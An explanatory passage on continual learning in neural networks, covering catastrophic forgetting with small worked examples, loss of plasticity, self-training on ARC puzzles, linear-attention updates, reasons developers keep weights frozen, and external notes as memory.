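A system that restores its old weights after each puzzle can't build on what it learned from earlier ones. Keeping the changes would let it accumulate experience, but training on new examples can erase old skills.

A network with one weight shows how training on a new task can undo earlier learning. Suppose the model is y = wx, and it first trains on an example in which 1 gives 2. Training sets w to 2. The model then trains on a new task in which 1 gives −1, which sets w to −1. On the first task, the model now outputs −1 instead of 2, so its squared error rises from 0 to 9.

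One weight can't fit both tasks, so some loss was unavoidable. But a model can forget the old task even when some choice of weights fits both. If we add a second input z, which is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, the model becomes y = wx + vz. With w = 2 and v = −3, it gets both tasks right.

Gradient descent on the new task alone doesn't find this solution. It starts from w = 2 and v = 0, which give an answer of 2 on the new task instead of −1. Both weights affect this answer equally, so training lowers each by 1.5, to w = 0.5 and v = −1.5. This corrects the new task's answer, but the old task's answer drops to 0.5, with a squared error of 2.25, because the new data didn't penalise changes in w.

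There are several ways to reduce the damage:

- Replay mixes old examples with new ones. In this example it leads to w = 2 and v = −3, but the developer has to keep the old data and spend time training on it again.
- A penalty can discourage weights from moving far from their old values. In the one-weight model, an equal penalty for moving away from 2 gives w = 0.5, with a squared error of 2.25 on both tasks.
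- The developer can freeze the old weights and train new ones. Freezing w at 2 gives v = −3, which solves both tasks. LoRA adapters use this idea, but the system then has to know which adapter to apply to each question.

In the opening example with x², training the extra unit caused no forgetting because the unit was switched off at the old examples. The last method works for the same reason. In a large language model, however, most weights affect many kinds of answer at once.

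### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that ReLU units can get stuck at zero. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1. If training on one task pushes b down to −5, the unit outputs zero for every input in that range. Small changes to b then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and further training on similar inputs can't make the unit active again.

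As more units go silent, fewer remain to learn the next task. A developer can reset a silent unit to new random values with little harm to the model, since the unit was contributing nothing. Resetting a unit that still contributes a little is riskier. Replay alone doesn't solve the problem of silent units, because old examples can't produce a gradient in a unit that is silent on them too.

### Learning from one's own work

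Continual learning also needs training data. A model can produce its own if there is a way to discard the errors. SOAR, a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer that won second prize for papers in 2025, fine-tunes a language model on records of its own searches for programs that solve ARC tasks. ARC Prize says this raised its performance on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

Nguyen and Trinh did something similar before the 2026 test. They had Qwen3.8-27B solve puzzles with known answers, then trained it on 1,036 of its lines of reasoning that reached the right grid. Its score in the competition setting rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but they attribute most of the rise to a better procedure for using the model. ARC Prize had measured about 42% for the original model without the time limit. Self-training therefore added fairly little, even with a perfect check on the final answers. A chatbot learning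 from ordinary conversations would rarely have such a check, and users might reward answers that are pleasing but wrong.

### Weights as short-term memory

Some models update a small set of weights within a single conversation and discard them afterward. The linear attention layer described earlier shows how this works. It added up contributions from examples in the prompt, and the result was equivalent to a step of gradient descent. The layer doesn't have to keep the examples themselves. It can keep a running list of weights w and update it after each example:

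w ← w + β (y − w · x) x

This is a gradient step that corrects the current error on the latest example. With β = 1 and w starting at (0, 0), the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 bring w to (2, −1), and the query (3, 1) gives 5, as before. A later example, (1, 0) → 4, changes w to (4, −1) and replaces the old answer for (1, 0).

The advantage over standard attention is that w stays the same size however long the text becomes. But this fixed size causes another form of forgetting. A list with two entries can hold only two independent associations, and any further association interferes with them.

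Layers of this type are already in use. Nguyen and Trinh note that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use Gated DeltaNet, a version of linear attention that applies this kind of update and can also let old contents fade. The other 16 use full attention. The permanent weights θ* stay frozen, so the model still counts as frozen in the usual sense, but part of its internal state changes by a learning rule as it processes input. This makes it harder to equate "frozen weights" with "no learning during use".

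### Why developers keep the weights frozen

No leading chatbot is publicly known to update its permanent weights as it talks to a user. Companies release new versions instead, and any learning from users happens between releases.

Forgetting is one reason to keep a model's weights fixed during use. A correction that one user needs may make the model worse for others, and a drop in some rarely used skill could go unnoticed for months.

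Changing the weights separately for each user would also take more storage and calculation. A server can handle many users at once because they all share the same weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 27 gigabytes, and a separate copy for each of a million users would take up 27 million gigabytes. Adapters a hundredth the size of the model would still take up 270,000 gigabytes, and the server would have to load the right one for each request. Training on a token also takes roughly three times as much calculation as reading it, because the gradient has to pass back through the network.

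Safety testing may be the hardest problem to solve. Developers test a particular set of weights, and the results may not hold after an update. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on ethical advice improved its behaviour in quite different dilemmas, which shows that an update on one subject can affect conduct on another. A user could also try to train bad behaviour into a model. If every user had a different version, a developer would need to test millions of models, or find limits on the updates that guarantee safe behaviour.

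Test-time training avoids part of this because it discards the changes after each problem. The developer still has to trust the temporary model while it answers.

### Notes and files as a substitute

A model with frozen weights can store what it learns outside them, as text or programs that go into later prompts. A person can read, correct or delete a note, which is much harder to do with a fact spread across billions of weights. Deleting a bad note also leaves the model's other skills intact.

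Several of the best systems for ARC-AGI-3 work this way. Frieder's agents test an idea about a game with a short series of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files that remain after the model's context fills up and is cleared. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in 2026 with a method that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code, according to Faisal.

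*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system in which the model writes a game's rules as a program. The system checks the program against every move so far and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings, so most of the possible score depended on how the system stored and used experience. Schema's figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers gave any game that scored below 80 a second run at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, but a second run is unlikely to explain such a large gap. NVIDIA (2026) likewise reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%.

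Simpler forms of memory were enough to win a prize earlier in the year. According to ARC Prize's account of the June winners, the first-place system deleted its oldest messages and kept only recent history. The runner-up rewrote a short set of reflections roughly every ten steps, and a separate routine stopped it from clicking on types of object that had never responded to clicks.

Notes work well for these games because a short program can express the rules. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words. A radiologist can write down what a tumour looks like, but a student who reads the description still won't be able to spot tumours as well as the radiologist does. Similarly, the note "forecast stronger storms" would not have taught FourCastNet how a Category 5 cyclone develops.

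A model also has to be able to use its notes. In Sharma and colleagues' tests with Brainfuck, a written description of the best strategy hardly helped the weaker models, while a library of working code greatly helped two of the three. The usefulness of a stored lesson therefore depends on skills already in the weights, and adding more notes doesn't improve those skills.

The amount of material matters too. If a 2,000-token file is included in 1,000 prompts, the model has to process 2 million tokens, and a large archive needs a search that finds the right note when it is needed. A ten-minute game hardly tests this. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark from November, aims to measure how systems acquire skills over the equivalent of a working lifetime.
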